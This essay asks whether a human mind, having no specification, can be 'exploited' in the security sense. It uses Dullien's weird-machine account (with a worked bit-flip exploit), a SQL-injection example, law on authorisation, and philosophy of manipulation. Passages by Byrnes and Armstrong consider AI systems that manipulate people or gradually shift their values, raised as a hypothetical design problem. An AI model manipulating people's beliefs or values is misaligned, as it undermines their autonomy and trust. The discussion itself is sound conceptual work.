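# What counts as exploiting a human mind that has no specification

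## What an exploit is in computer security, and why it needs an intended behaviour

In computer security, an exploit is an input that makes a program do something its makers did not intend. This definition assumes that the program has an intended behaviour. Most programs do, whether it is set out in a design document, captured in a set of tests, or only in the programmer's head. Nobody specified how the human mind should behave. People still speak of hacking and exploiting minds, and it is unclear whether they are making a precise claim or using a metaphor.

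In a common fraud, a text message that appears to come from the recipient's bank warns of a negative balance and threatens to lock the account within a short time. The recipient hurries to do as it says. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, an online catalogue that describes psychological attacks in the language of computer security, classifies the vulnerability in this case as loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. It classifies the exploits as the feelings of scarcity and of missing out that the threat sets off.

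The bank message was a lie and did harm, and we can say so without calling it an exploit. "Exploit" adds the claim that the message made the recipient's mind work in a way it is not supposed to work. The catalogue similarly defines hacking as using a thing in ways "not originally intended", and an exploit as something that causes "unprescribed" behaviour. Yet the recipient worried about losing money and acted quickly to keep it, which would have been the right reaction if the warning had been real. The catalogue also treats skateboarding as a hack of the human ability to balance on two legs. Skateboarding has no victim, so departure from an original purpose cannot be all that worries people about the bank message.

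Security professionals do talk this way. K. Melton, writing as cptkj in *Intro to Reality Pentesting*, describes most of the world's five billion connected minds as running "unpatched cognitive firmware". The security technologist Bruce Schneier recommended the essay to his readers in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* (2026), calling its parallels with IT systems fascinating. But Melton concedes that the patching metaphor is misleading, since nobody can push an update to a person's habits and social surroundings. She also concedes that her field has no equivalent of the written authorisation that security testers get before they attack a system.

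### The intended machine and its emulator

Security practitioners built exploits for decades without an agreed definition of the term. They spoke of programming a "weird machine" inside the target. That expression goes back to a 2009 talk, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, and people used it loosely for years afterwards. The security researcher Thomas Dullien defined the expression precisely in 2017.

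In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien describes the software the developer wanted to write as a finite-state machine. Such a machine is always in one of a limited number of states, moves between them according to its input, and sometimes produces output. Dullien calls this the *intended finite-state machine*. It is an abstraction, so nobody can run it. Instead, a program runs on a general-purpose processor, and Dullien treats that program as an emulator, an imitation of the intended machine that may contain faults.

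His running example is a tiny server that keeps secrets. A user sends it two 32-bit numbers, a password and a secret. If the password is new, the server stores the pair. If the server already holds that password, it outputs the matching secret and deletes the stored pair. It holds up to 5,000 pairs and returns an error when it is full or when either number is zero.

A processor and its memory can take on vastly more states than the intended machine has. Dullien sorts them into three kinds:

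- A *sane* state corresponds to a state of the intended machine. In the server, the memory cells hold exactly the pairs that the intended machine would be remembering at that moment.
- A *transitory* state occurs partway through an intended step, for instance when the program has written down a new password but not yet its secret. Whatever anyone sends next, the program will complete the step before it outputs anything, so these states are harmless.
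- A *weird* state is any state of neither kind. Two entries with the same password would be an example. The intended machine has no such state, and so nothing in the design settles what should happen next.

A program can enter a weird state because of a programmer's mistake, a hardware fault, or an error in storing or transmitting the program. It usually keeps running, applying its normal operations to a memory state nobody designed them for, and every further input changes that memory again. An attacker who works out how inputs change the memory can choose inputs that steer the program. Those inputs then act as instructions in an accidental programming language, and the accidental computer that executes them is the weird machine.

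To distinguish security problems from other malfunctions, Dullien uses *security properties*, which are statements about the intended machine's states, inputs and outputs. He counts them as part of the machine's specification, the written or implicit statement of how it should behave. For the server, the property is that a user has to know or guess a password to get the secret behind it. Dullien defines this precisely with a game. A defender draws a password and a secret at random and stores them. The attacker fixes a strategy beforehand and may interact with the server both before and after the defender does. If the attacker takes n steps in total, the chance of obtaining the defender's secret must be at most n/2³², which is what blind guessing would achieve. An attacker who guesses right at the first attempt does the defender as much harm as a break-in would, but doesn't violate the property,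 because it limits only the probability of success.

*Exploitation* has three stages. The attacker brings the program into a suitable sane state, moves it from there into a weird state, and programs the weird machine until a security property fails. In Dullien's terms, an exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks a security property.

### One flipped bit

Dullien wrote two versions of the server, both emulating the same intended machine. One keeps its pairs in a flat array, a row of memory cells that the program searches from the beginning each time. The other uses linked lists, which are more efficient and store each entry in three cells, for the password, the secret, and the address of the next entry. He lets the attacker halt the program at any moment, flip one bit of memory anywhere outside the first seven cells, and then resume the program, which few real attackers can do.

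Against the linked lists, one bit is enough. The attack goes as follows.

1. The attacker stores and withdraws several pairs, so that one of the attacker's own entries ends up directly in front of the defender's.
2. The attacker flips a bit in a stored address, which moves it along by one cell. The program now reads the attacker's entry from the wrong starting point. It takes the attacker's secret for a password, the address after it for a secret, and the next cell, which really holds the defender's password, for an address.
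3. The attacker sends the number that now serves as a password. The program outputs the supposed secret and releases the three cells for reuse, as it does after every withdrawal. In doing so it writes an address into the third cell and overwrites the defender's password. In Dullien's walkthrough the new value is 12.
4. The attacker sends 12 as a password and receives the defender's secret.

After the bit flip, the program still executed every instruction in order. Dullien stresses this because many defences concentrate on stopping attackers from diverting a program's flow of control, which this attacker didn't need to do. The attack worked through the server's ordinary operations. The bank message seems similar in this respect, since the fraud worked through ordinary concern about money.

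The flat array withstands the same attacker. A flipped bit can have only five effects there. Three of them alter a stored password or secret, or blank out a password, and leave the program in a sane state. An attacker who already knew the password could have got the same result by withdrawing the pair and storing another, and one who did not know it gains nothing. The other two effects do produce weird states, namely a duplicated password or an entry whose secret is zero. From these the program can only move to a state of the same type or back to a sane one. Dullien proves that an attacker who cannot flip bits could obtain the same output with at most 10,000 additional steps, so the flip confers no real advantage. (He assumes, without proving it, that the array version is secure as long as nobody tampers with its memory.)

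So a program can be in a weird state and still be safe from this attacker. The abnormal state and the broken standard are separate parts of the definition, and an account of exploiting minds would need both. Someone who is exhausted or infatuated is in an unusual state, but that does not mean anyone has exploited them.

### Where the intended behaviour comes from

Dullien begins with a machine that exists only in thought because, he writes, when a security problem comes from the software, it is "impossible to even define 'flaw'" without considering what a bug-free version would have been. Physically, a weird state is a pattern of bits like any other. The linked-list program would even be a faultless implementation of a different intended machine, one whose designer wanted it to output the secret after that exact series of events. The behaviour is a failure only because this developer wanted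 something else.

He also admits that the intended machine can be hard to find. In real software it is "only implicitly specified", and programmers often have to work from a "non-existent or highly incomplete specification", which is one source of the mistakes that attackers use. If an exploit required a written specification, a large share of real exploits would not count, so the lack of one is not enough to show that a mind can't be exploited. But an undocumented program still has a developer who wanted it to do something, and one could ask whether they meant it to give strangers the secret. A sceptic about "exploiting" minds will point out that a mind has no developer either.

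*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) bases the standard on the programming language rather than on what the developer had in mind. It argues that Dullien's intended machine is underspecified and that programmers seldom think in state machines. Programmers write in a high-level source language, and a compiler translates their code into a lower-level target language. Under the paper's definition, an attack counts as an exploit if it makes the translated program behave in a way that no surrounding code in the source language could have produced. In symbols, an attacking context A exploits a program V when there is no source-language context C such that B(C[V]) ↦ B(A[V↓]). V↓ is the compiled program, B stands for behaviour, square brackets mean that two pieces of code run together, and ↦ means "corresponds to".

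Their first example is a database query. The source program takes a user's number and returns that user's record. The compiler turns the query into text and pastes in whatever the user typed. If an attacker types "0 OR true", the database returns every user's record. No input to the source program could have had this effect, because it accepts only whole numbers.

The language-based definition is exact, whereas Dullien's relies on a mental picture. Paykin and colleagues count an unintended jump from one sane state to another as an exploit, but Dullien does not, because no weird state occurs. This difference matters for minds, because people can be in perfectly ordinary states both before and after someone tricks them. A program that always stores its users' passwords in plain text is insecure by any ordinary standard, but under the language-based definition nobody can exploit it, because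 the source program already behaves that way. Paykin and colleagues also had to decide whether to count code that breaks the rules of the C language harmlessly. They left it out "after some debate" because it did not match their informal idea of an exploit, and they allow that some readers may disagree.

So a more definite standard can replace the designer's intentions, but people then judge that standard by whether it gives the right answers. The same is true of any *substitute standard* for the mind, meaning anything offered in place of the missing specification. If we allow such substitutes, an exploit in the broad sense is an input or influence that uses a system's own workings to produce a result that some standard for the system rules out.

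### Authorisation and "hacks"

Suppose a thief finds the defender's password on a slip of paper and types it into Dullien's server. The server returns the secret, as its designer intended, and no weird state occurs. Most people would still say that the thief had broken in. They are thinking of authorisation, a looser notion that criminal law also uses. The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information.

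In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court of the United States considered what "exceeds authorized access" means in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a law enforcement database in return for about $5,000. He used his own valid credentials, but he knew that his department forbade such searches. A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Act. It said liability depends on a "gates-up-or-down inquiry": a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it, and an improper motive does not make permitted access a violation. As the Cato Institute pointed out, a footnote leaves open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do as well.

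Authorisation is an attractive model because it requires only someone with the standing to let others in or keep them out, not a theory of how the system ought to work. For a mind, the obvious candidate is the person whose mind it is. But Van Buren's case exposes a weakness in the model. A gates-up-or-down test does not catch people who have been let in and then abuse their position, and much of what people call manipulation happens between friends, partners and colleagues, who have usually been let in already.

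Schneier's definition of a hack is looser still and covers cases where no barrier blocks access. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) defines a hack as something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor anticipated, and describes hacking as "following the rules, but subverting their intent". Schneier's favourite example is the tax code. Companies such as Google and Apple combined Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to move profits to places with little or no tax. They broke no rule, and no legislature had planned for the combination. A mistake in the rules is not enough to make a hack possible. A typing error in the American tax law of 2017 gave bereaved military families unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more, but Schneier classes it as a bug and not a vulnerability, since nobody could use it to pay less. *The Big Idea* (Schneier, 2023) puts "allowed" in quotation marks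 when applying it to loopholes.

If the rules permit a hack, only the intent behind them can condemn it, and that intent is often obscure or disputed. Schneier accepts that his definition is subjective. His examples suggest that communities often decide afterwards whether to allow a hack. In *A Hacker's Mind*, he recounts how a Formula 1 team arrived with a six-wheeled car in 1975, when the rule book didn't specify the number of wheels. The sport's governing body later required exactly four. Other hacks, such as the filibuster, became normal practice. Where no governing body exists, he looks to courts to decide which hacks to keep. Schneier includes brains among the things people can hack, because he says they evolved for a different setting, but a brain has no rule book and no governing body that could amend one.

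### The vocabulary of influence

Philosophers discuss cases like the bank message under the heading of manipulation. The broadest term is *influence*, which covers any act or output that changes what a person believes, wants, feels or does, and implies no criticism. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, remarks that it can be read as covering all of human communication. *Rational persuasion* is influence that works by offering reasons the person can assess, and *coercion* works by force or threats. *Manipulation* is the usual word for influence that is neither of these and is normally open to criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. He might now exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she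 relies on his.

There are three main competing accounts of what makes influence exploitative, and each offers a standard to use in place of a specification. On the *bypass account*, influence is exploitative when it goes around or damages the person's capacity to respond to reasons. (On a close rival, the *mistake account*, it is exploitative when it leads the person into a faulty belief, desire, emotion or choice.) On the *consent account*, influence is exploitative when the person has not validly agreed to be influenced in that way. On the *endorsement account*, it is exploitative when the person would reject it under specified better conditions of judgement, such as fuller information or more time to reflect.

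## The argument that a mind without a specification cannot be exploited

A sceptic can turn the security definition of an exploit against anyone who talks about hacking minds. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An exploit makes a system depart from its intended behaviour.
2. A system can depart from its intended behaviour only if some standard settles what that behaviour is.
3. The human mind has no such standard.
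4. Therefore nobody can exploit a human mind. People influence one another, and they dislike some of the influence.

The conclusion goes too far, because the lie in the bank message would be objectionable even if all the premises were true. The sceptic can conclude only that the word "exploit" adds nothing to the ordinary complaints.

The premise about intended behaviour fits Dullien's definition but not that of Paykin and colleagues, who take their standard from the programming language. The sceptic could allow for this by replacing "intended behaviour" with "behaviour that some standard permits", but the premise about the mind then becomes much harder to defend. Nobody wrote a specification for the mind, but some standard may still apply to it, since people constantly call beliefs false, fears groundless and decisions foolish. The argument looks strong partly because "no such standard"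 can mean either the obvious claim that nobody wrote a specification or the disputed claim that no standard applies.

Few people would deny that a departure needs a standard, but a standard can exist before anyone can state it. Native speakers notice that a sentence is ungrammatical long before they can state the rule it breaks, and Dullien accepts that developers usually leave the intended machine implicit. So philosophers' failure to agree on a definition of manipulation is only weak evidence that it is no different from other kinds of influence.

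Defenders of the bypass, mistake and endorsement accounts reject the claim that the mind has no standard. The standard is the person's capacity to respond to reasons on the bypass account, the norms for sound beliefs, desires, emotions and choices on the mistake account, and what the person would judge under better conditions on the endorsement account. Defenders of the consent account need not dispute the claim. They deny that an exploit has to involve a departure from intended behaviour, because trespass depends on permission, as in the case of the thief with the password.

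### Goals that change under influence

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the best recent case that the standard is missing, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). (An ontology is a set of basic categories for describing the world.) Byrnes starts from the common hope that AI systems will help people achieve their goals without manipulating them. He worries about a system whose goal is to maximize people's pleasure, and which gradually shifts their norms until they accept a future they would now reject. A rule against manipulation might prevent this, but only if someone can define manipulation.

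Helping a person reach a goal makes sense only if the goal is reasonably settled. Byrnes points out that people's goals are often unsettled and that other people can change them. A friend's advice and a cult leader's brainwashing can both change what a person wants, and Byrnes cannot find a principled line between the two. Asking the person afterwards whether they are glad of the change does not distinguish them, because successful brainwashing leaves a person glad that it happened.

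Byrnes thinks people believe in such a line because of how they picture free will. When we watch someone reach for a cup of coffee, we can't predict each movement of the arm, but we can predict that they will end up drinking. He thinks we explain this by imagining a source of wanting inside the person, which he calls the Active Self. We also imagine that nothing causes it, so any outside explanation of a want seems to take the want away from the self. Someone who learns that an empty stomach releases ghrelin, a hormone that makes people hungry, may feel slightly "puppeteered" by it.

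Suppose Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We say that Bob used Ahmed as an instrument because we trace the causes of the press back through Ahmed and stop at Bob's free will. But Bob's desires have causes too, and so do the desires Ahmed has when nobody is deceiving him. If the difference between counsel and manipulation depends on whose free will starts the chain of causes, there is no difference, because no such chain starts inside a person.

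Byrnes adds that the better an observer can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether that person is exercising agency. He compares this to balancing a pile of rocks, where nobody asks whether the rocks are getting what they want. He also calls "counsel" and "manipulation" an *emotive conjugation*, meaning that speakers use one word or the other for the same conduct depending on whether they approve of it.

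Byrnes accepts that a concept can be sound even if the folk theory behind it is wrong. Intuitive physics contains errors, yet many of its notions correspond to something in real physics. He therefore considers replacements that other researchers have proposed. Max Harms suggested comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalising any difference. Harms admits that this would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Abram Demski's "Vingean agency" identifies an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means. But a person who was brainwashed into wanting paperclips and then devised a brilliant plan for making them would still be an agent in this sense. Another proposal would have an adviser avoid trying to bring about any particular desire in the listener. Byrnes finds this close to ordinary intuition,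 but he doubts that anyone can explain a difficult new idea without caring whether the listener grasps it, and what people believe affects what they want.

Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no "True Name", or none that would help in building safe AI, and he presents this as a guess. He takes the term from the researcher John Wentworth and uses it to mean a definition that holds up even when a powerful system searches it for loopholes. The story about free will explains why people might expect a definition where none exists, but it can't show that none exists. For that, Byrnes relies on the failure of the replacements he has examined.

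### Replies to Byrnes

Some commenters on the post denied that the concept needs free will. One described deception using only beliefs and preferences. A tells H something false or partly true, H predictably forms a mistaken belief, and H acts on it in a way that serves A. This description covers both Bob's button and the bank message, and it applies whatever caused A's and H's preferences. Byrnes answered that the description depends partly on an observer who takes H's side. But H's belief is false whichever side the observer takes. The description does, however, leave out people who change someone's values while telling only the truth.

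Another commenter accepted free will but rejected the idea that it is uncaused. On this view, people act freely when the most important explanation of what they do ends in their own psychology, even though their psychology has causes. The most important explanation of Ahmed's press is Bob's lie, so the view correctly implies that Ahmed did not act freely. Deciding which explanation matters most takes judgement, but historians and accident investigators do this all the time.

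Harms defended his proposal by distinguishing values from plans. If an AI tells someone that the store is closed, it changes their plan to go there but not what they care about. If it tells them intense stories about the suffering of pigs, it may change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes had objected that even plain facts can change what people want, but he amended the post to say that this might be an overstatement. Under Harms's distinction, much ordinary advice is unproblematic. However, the distinction does not separate good changes of value from bad ones, and Harms himself worries that an AI could warp his values with a series of facts.

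A commenter suggested asking instead whether the outcome depends on the listener. If an adviser is determined to make everyone want pink ponies, we can predict how the conversation will end without knowing anything about the listener, who may hate horses. To predict the result of honest counsel, we would have to know the listener. The bank fraud fails this test, since the fraudster wants the same response from everyone who gets the message. But a good mathematics teacher also brings every pupil to the same theorem, and the commenter conceded that intelligent listeners will sometimes converge. A fixed outcome is therefore a reason to suspect manipulation, but it can't define it.

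Wentworth argued that a True Name probably exists. A general intelligence solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones. If the part working on one of them could overwrite the goals of the other parts to get more help, the whole would never solve anything complicated. So any capable mind must have some way to stop its parts manipulating one another, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would converge on a natural solution. Another commenter illustrated the point with someone who needs to buy food. That person might tie a string around a finger as a reminder, but would not seriously consider vomiting to be hungrier later. Byrnes replied that the brain has no such separate parts, and that people keep the larger goal in mind while they work on a smaller one. Wentworth's argument is at best a reason to keep looking. He calls it "frustratingly non-constructive", since it gives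 almost no indication of what the solution is.

### Explaining and manipulating use the same moves

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in 2019 without relying on free will. He considered a well-meaning expert who wants to tell a less intelligent listener something important. The expert simplifies, leaves out irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, stresses whatever helps the listener see the point, and plays down whatever would confuse them. A clever manipulator does the same. A rule requiring honesty won't distinguish the two, because people can manipulate by choosing which truths to tell or, even when they tell the whole truth, by choosing the order in which they present the facts.

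Armstrong thought the only remaining difference was whether the listener ended up understanding the situation better. Understanding is hard to measure. It is also an odd standard, because developers who reward an AI for producing it are rewarding the AI for causing a particular state of mind. People usually object to manipulation because of the means, whatever state of mind it leads to.

One reader showed in a comment that better understanding isn't a sufficient test, using the example of a two-armed bandit. In this standard problem, a player chooses between two slot machines, or arms, whose average payouts are unknown. The player in the example always picks the arm with the higher estimated payout.

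| | First arm | Second arm |
|---|---|---|
| Player's initial estimate | 1 | 2 |
| True average payout | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Estimate after many true results from the second arm | 1 | about 2/3 |

The player starts out too optimistic about both arms but ranks them correctly, and so picks the second. Then an informant supplies a long run of genuine results from the second arm only. The player's estimate for that arm falls from 2 towards 2/3, while the estimate for the first arm stays at 1. The player switches to the first arm and earns 1/2 per go on average instead of 2/3. This choice is worse even though the player's beliefs are more accurate than before, since the error about the second arm has shrunk from 4/3 to almost nothing and the error about the first arm has not changed.

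Very little data is enough. In the example, each initial estimate is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. If individual results are equally noisy and happen to average exactly 2/3, the player's estimate for the second arm after n results is (2 + 2n/3)/(1 + n), which is 1 after three results and below 1 after four. But the harm may not last. If the player keeps learning and results from the first arm average 1/2, the estimate for that arm will be (1 + n/2)/(1 + n). After three results this is 0.625, which is below 2/3, so the player returns to the second arm. An informant who wants to do lasting harm therefore needs a one-off decision or a victim who doesn't check. The bank message discouraged checking by setting a short deadline.

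The reader thought that doing this deliberately should count as manipulation. That judgment is evidence against using understanding as the test, but it does not support the sceptic, because the example works only if one arm is in fact better for the player. The player wants a high payout throughout, whatever the informant does. Byrnes's cases are harder because, when influence changes what people want, there may be no fixed payout by which to judge their choices.

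Another reader objected that teachers assess understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular education as indoctrination. He meant that "we have to use part of our values" to distinguish the two, not that nobody can.

### Incoherent, vague or dependent on values

Byrnes, Armstrong and their commenters raise several distinct objections to the notion of exploiting a mind, some far more damaging than others. The most serious is that the notion is incoherent, meaning it contradicts itself, so no consistent rule could match it. Byrnes's diagnosis supports this objection to the picture of an uncaused self. The objection would defeat the notion of exploitation if people had no other way to sort cases, but the description of A deceiving H picks out many of the same cases without that picture. Byrnes accepts that an incoherent everyday notion can exist alongside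 a well-defined one that captures much of it, and he considers it pointless to argue about whether the everyday notion was "really" an attempt at the well-defined one.

The charge of vagueness is milder. A vague notion has borderline cases that nothing settles, but it may have many clear cases too. Armstrong's conclusion was of this kind. He saw no boundary between manipulation and explanation, but thought that extreme manipulation differs from explanation and that banning certain practices might help.

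Some philosophers think manipulation is a vague concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes those who reject a strict definition on principle from those who doubt that we need one. Felicia Ackerman, who rejects it on principle, argued in 1995 that the word "manipulation" shows *combinatorial vagueness*. Manipulation is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethical conduct, the inhibition of rational deliberation and appeals to non-rational impulses, but none of these features is sufficient for manipulation, and no single one is necessary.

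Cohen (2025) goes further in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, arguing that rational persuasion and other influence are so intertwined that we can't define manipulation by contrasting the two. As the features of an influence gradually change, we reach a threshold where we start to see it as manipulation, that is, as one person operating another like a machine. These features include exploiting the target's psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. Cohen treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*, meaning that a case belongs to it to the extent that it resembles the clearest examples. The bank message has all of these features. Dressing up for a job interview also tries to influence someone by means other than argument, but everyone expects it, and it is much further from the clear examples.

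Cohen's theory does not fully answer the sceptic. If the line depends on our perception, our approval may affect where we draw it, as Byrnes says of the choice between "counsel" and "manipulation". The comparison with a machine is also less useful to an observer who can predict people so well that they all resemble machines. And the theory does not identify which influence is bad. Cohen's *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* argues that manipulation is often but not inherently bad, and even counts calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to smooth a conversation as manipulation. Anyone using his cluster concept to explain exploitation would also have to explain what makes some manipulation objectionable.

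Others do practical work without a definition. Anne Barnhill recommends finding the specific feature that provoked the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. In the bank message, those features would be the lie and the deadline. Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Manipulation* (2025), doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify what governments should regulate.

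Vagueness is a small defect for courts and critics, who can deal with borderline cases as they arise. It matters more if someone trains a powerful AI to satisfy a rule, because the training may favour borderline conduct that the rule fails to exclude. Byrnes wants a True Name for that reason, but the lack of one does not show that there are no clear cases of exploitation.

The remaining charge is that the notion depends on values, so two people could agree on all the facts of a case and still classify it differently. Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, asks what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. She reports that most philosophers think they can answer in non-moral terms, without referring to any other wrong. Gibert disagrees, and thinks that important moral questions about manipulation don't require a definition of it. In an abstract reprinted on the German website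 Soziopolis, she calls her position the *Reductive View* and explains the wrong through our rights against interference by other people. Those rights may rest on our capacity for autonomous action, but they are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

On the Reductive View, the question about the bank message is which of the recipient's rights the fraudster violated. Answering it doesn't require deciding whether the recipient's mind worked as it should, so objecting to the message no longer requires a specification of the mind. A sceptic about exploits could welcome this. But it undercuts the claim that there is only influence, some of which people dislike, because violating someone's rights is more than doing something they dislike.

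Gibert supports her case with examples of seemingly permissible manipulation from legal advocacy, negotiation and games. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to her, objects that people dispute whether manipulative tactics are moral in just these settings, so her intuitions about them aren't persuasive. It also argues that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default.

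Dependence on values would be a defect if it made the notion circular. Allen Wood warns against definitions with the moral verdict built in, such as "murder is wrongful homicide". He thinks moral argument should identify facts that give us reason to condemn something. If "exploiting a mind" meant only "influencing it wrongly", nobody could use the phrase to explain why the influence was wrong.

Dullien's definition of an exploit depends on values without being circular. Once we know what the developer wanted, we can work out which inputs defeat that wish. Everyone also agrees that the developer's wishes are the ones that count. But a person may judge a conversation differently before and after it changes what they want.

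## Evolution, rationality and observed choice as substitutes for a specification

If a conversation can change how a person judges it, a standard that does not depend on asking them would help. Biology might supply one, since natural selection shaped the brain somewhat as a developer shapes a program. The rules of logic and probability might supply another, because they apply to everyone who reasons. Or an observer could infer what people want from what they choose.

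### What natural selection favoured

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed a theory of purposes in nature in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but in Millikan's theory only pumping is the heart's *proper function*, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping, and this is part of why hearts exist today. Roughly, an item has the proper function F if it descends by copying from earlier items that did F, and doing F helps explain why the copying continued.

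This gives a standard without a designer. Because the function depends on history, a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it defective. Success doesn't have to be common either. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but that is still their function. Millikan also ties each function to the conditions in which ancestors performed it. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies. A frog will also snap at a lead pellet that an experimenter rolls past it. The frog is healthy, but the snap fails to perform its function because the usual link between small dark things and food is missing.

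The bank message resembles the pellet. Suppose people tend to believe what others tell them because, in the past, speakers were honest often enough for the habit to produce useful true beliefs. The fraudster's text triggers that habit with a lie. The recipient's mind is working normally but forms a false belief, which the habit did not evolve to produce. That fits the broad definition of an exploit quite well.

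Schneier makes a looser appeal to evolution. He says the brain evolved to keep us alive and, more importantly, reproducing, and is better suited to life in small family groups in the East African highlands of 100,000 BCE than to modern New York or Delhi. People overestimate the danger of terrorism, for example, because it is vivid and random. This mismatch may well explain why some tricks work. But a new use for an old ability need not harm anyone, as with skateboarding, and people could have deceived each other even in the surroundings that suit the brain best.

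A more serious difficulty is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Sexual desire spread because it led to children, and a couple who use contraception act on the desire while preventing the children. Millikan's theory does not imply that anything in the couple is defective, just as it does not imply that the frog is. But a function still goes unperformed. If that is enough to make the bank message an exploit, it also wrongly makes the doctor who prescribes the pill an exploiter. The same standard would wrongly clear someone who secretly sabotaged a partner's contraception of exploitation, because the sabotage would help the partner's body do its job.

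Evolved functions come in chains. The heart contracts, which moves blood, which feeds the tissues, which keeps the animal alive, which lets it breed. A defender of evolved function could therefore propose judging influence by the early links, such as whether beliefs are true and whether fears pick out real dangers, and ignoring the number of offspring. This is sensible, but biology gives no reason to stop at one link rather than another. We would stop at true belief because we value it, and we might have to value it even where evolution favors error. If slightly overconfident people left more descendants, for example, a friend who told someone the truth about their abilities would be interfering with an evolved function.

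### Reciprocity as a vulnerability

People generally return favours. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy lists this norm of reciprocity as a vulnerability because an attacker can give someone a gift to get something back. The entry also calls the norm critical to human culture and says society would dissolve at once without it. The taxonomy says the word "vulnerability" is misleading here and explains that it means a potential for misuse. It compares the norm to an operating system's ability to encrypt files, which protects the owner but can also be used by a criminal to lock the files and keep the key.

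The "door in the face" technique relies on reciprocity. The attacker asks for something large, expecting a refusal, then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. The target sees the smaller request as a concession and feels obliged to make one in return. Computers can also trigger reciprocity. Schneier describes an experiment in which a computer told people obviously fictional "personal information" about itself, and they tended to respond with real information about themselves.

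Evolved function explains part of what is wrong with these techniques. Suppose the habit of returning favours spread because people who returned them kept receiving help. In the door-in-the-face technique, the target repays a concession for which the attacker gave up nothing, and in the experiment, people repaid a computer for sharing a confidence when it had none to share. Both resemble the frog's pellet. A shopkeeper who hands out free cheese in the hope of a sale is different, because the customer gets real cheese and enjoys it, and buying some in return is the sort of exchange that reciprocity supports.

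The taxonomy defines a "threat actor" as anyone who is not completely transparent about their intentions, so it would still count the shopkeeper as one unless the purpose of the cheese was plain. It would also count a newcomer who brings wine to the neighbours and doesn't mention hoping to make friends. Both judgements rest on a moral demand for openness, which may be reasonable, at least in a milder form, but doesn't follow from the evolution of reciprocity.

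### Biases and the environments they fit

From the 1970s onwards, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky compared people's judgements with the rules of logic, probability and expected utility, and catalogued the systematic departures as biases. Dan Ariely and colleagues demonstrated one of these biases, anchoring, in an experiment where the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate and wine. If the rules of rationality serve as a specification for the mind, an exploit is an influence that works by making someone break them. A seller would clearly be using an exploit by mentioning a large, irrelevant number just before inviting offers.

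The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that these rules are often the wrong standard. He argues for *ecological rationality*, the view that a way of reasoning is rational to the extent that it fits the environment it is used in. Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked American and German students which city had more inhabitants, San Diego or San Antonio. About two-thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, while all of the Germans did, although they knew less about American cities. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio and chose the name they recognised, which is a good rule when larger cities get mentioned more often.

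Under ecological rationality, an exploiter is someone who breaks the link between a rule of thumb and its environment. Advertisers do this when they make a brand familiar by repetition, so that shoppers who choose the name they know are responding to advertising spending rather than quality. Unlike evolved function, ecological rationality considers the environment in which people live now, and it judges a rule by how well it serves a goal such as accuracy, speed or saving money. Someone has to choose both the goal and the environment. If the chosen environment is a market where every familiar brand became familiar through advertising, choosing the familiar one is already a poor rule, and no single advertiser has broken a link that held before.

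### Whether a framing effect is an error

Kahneman and Tversky's best-known evidence against human rationality concerns *framing effects*, in which two descriptions of the same facts lead people to different choices. In 1981 they asked participants to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two health programmes. One group of 152 read how many people each programme would save, and another group of 155 read how many would die.

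| Description | Certain programme | Share choosing it | Risky programme | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people saved | 72% | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so the certain programme is the same in both descriptions. The risky programme is the same too, and on average it also saves 200 people. But most participants who read about lives saved chose the certain programme, and most who read about deaths chose the risky one. If the two descriptions are equivalent, the majority in at least one group was responding to something irrelevant.

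Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson questioned this equivalence in 2003. They asked people to describe a 4-ounce cup containing 2 ounces of water. When the cup had started empty, 88% called it half full, but when it had started full, people tended to call it half empty. Speakers' choice between describing a medical treatment by its survival rate and by its death rate varied in a similar way. In further experiments, listeners who heard "half empty" correctly inferred that the cup used to be full. So a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions can give the listener information that is in neither description.

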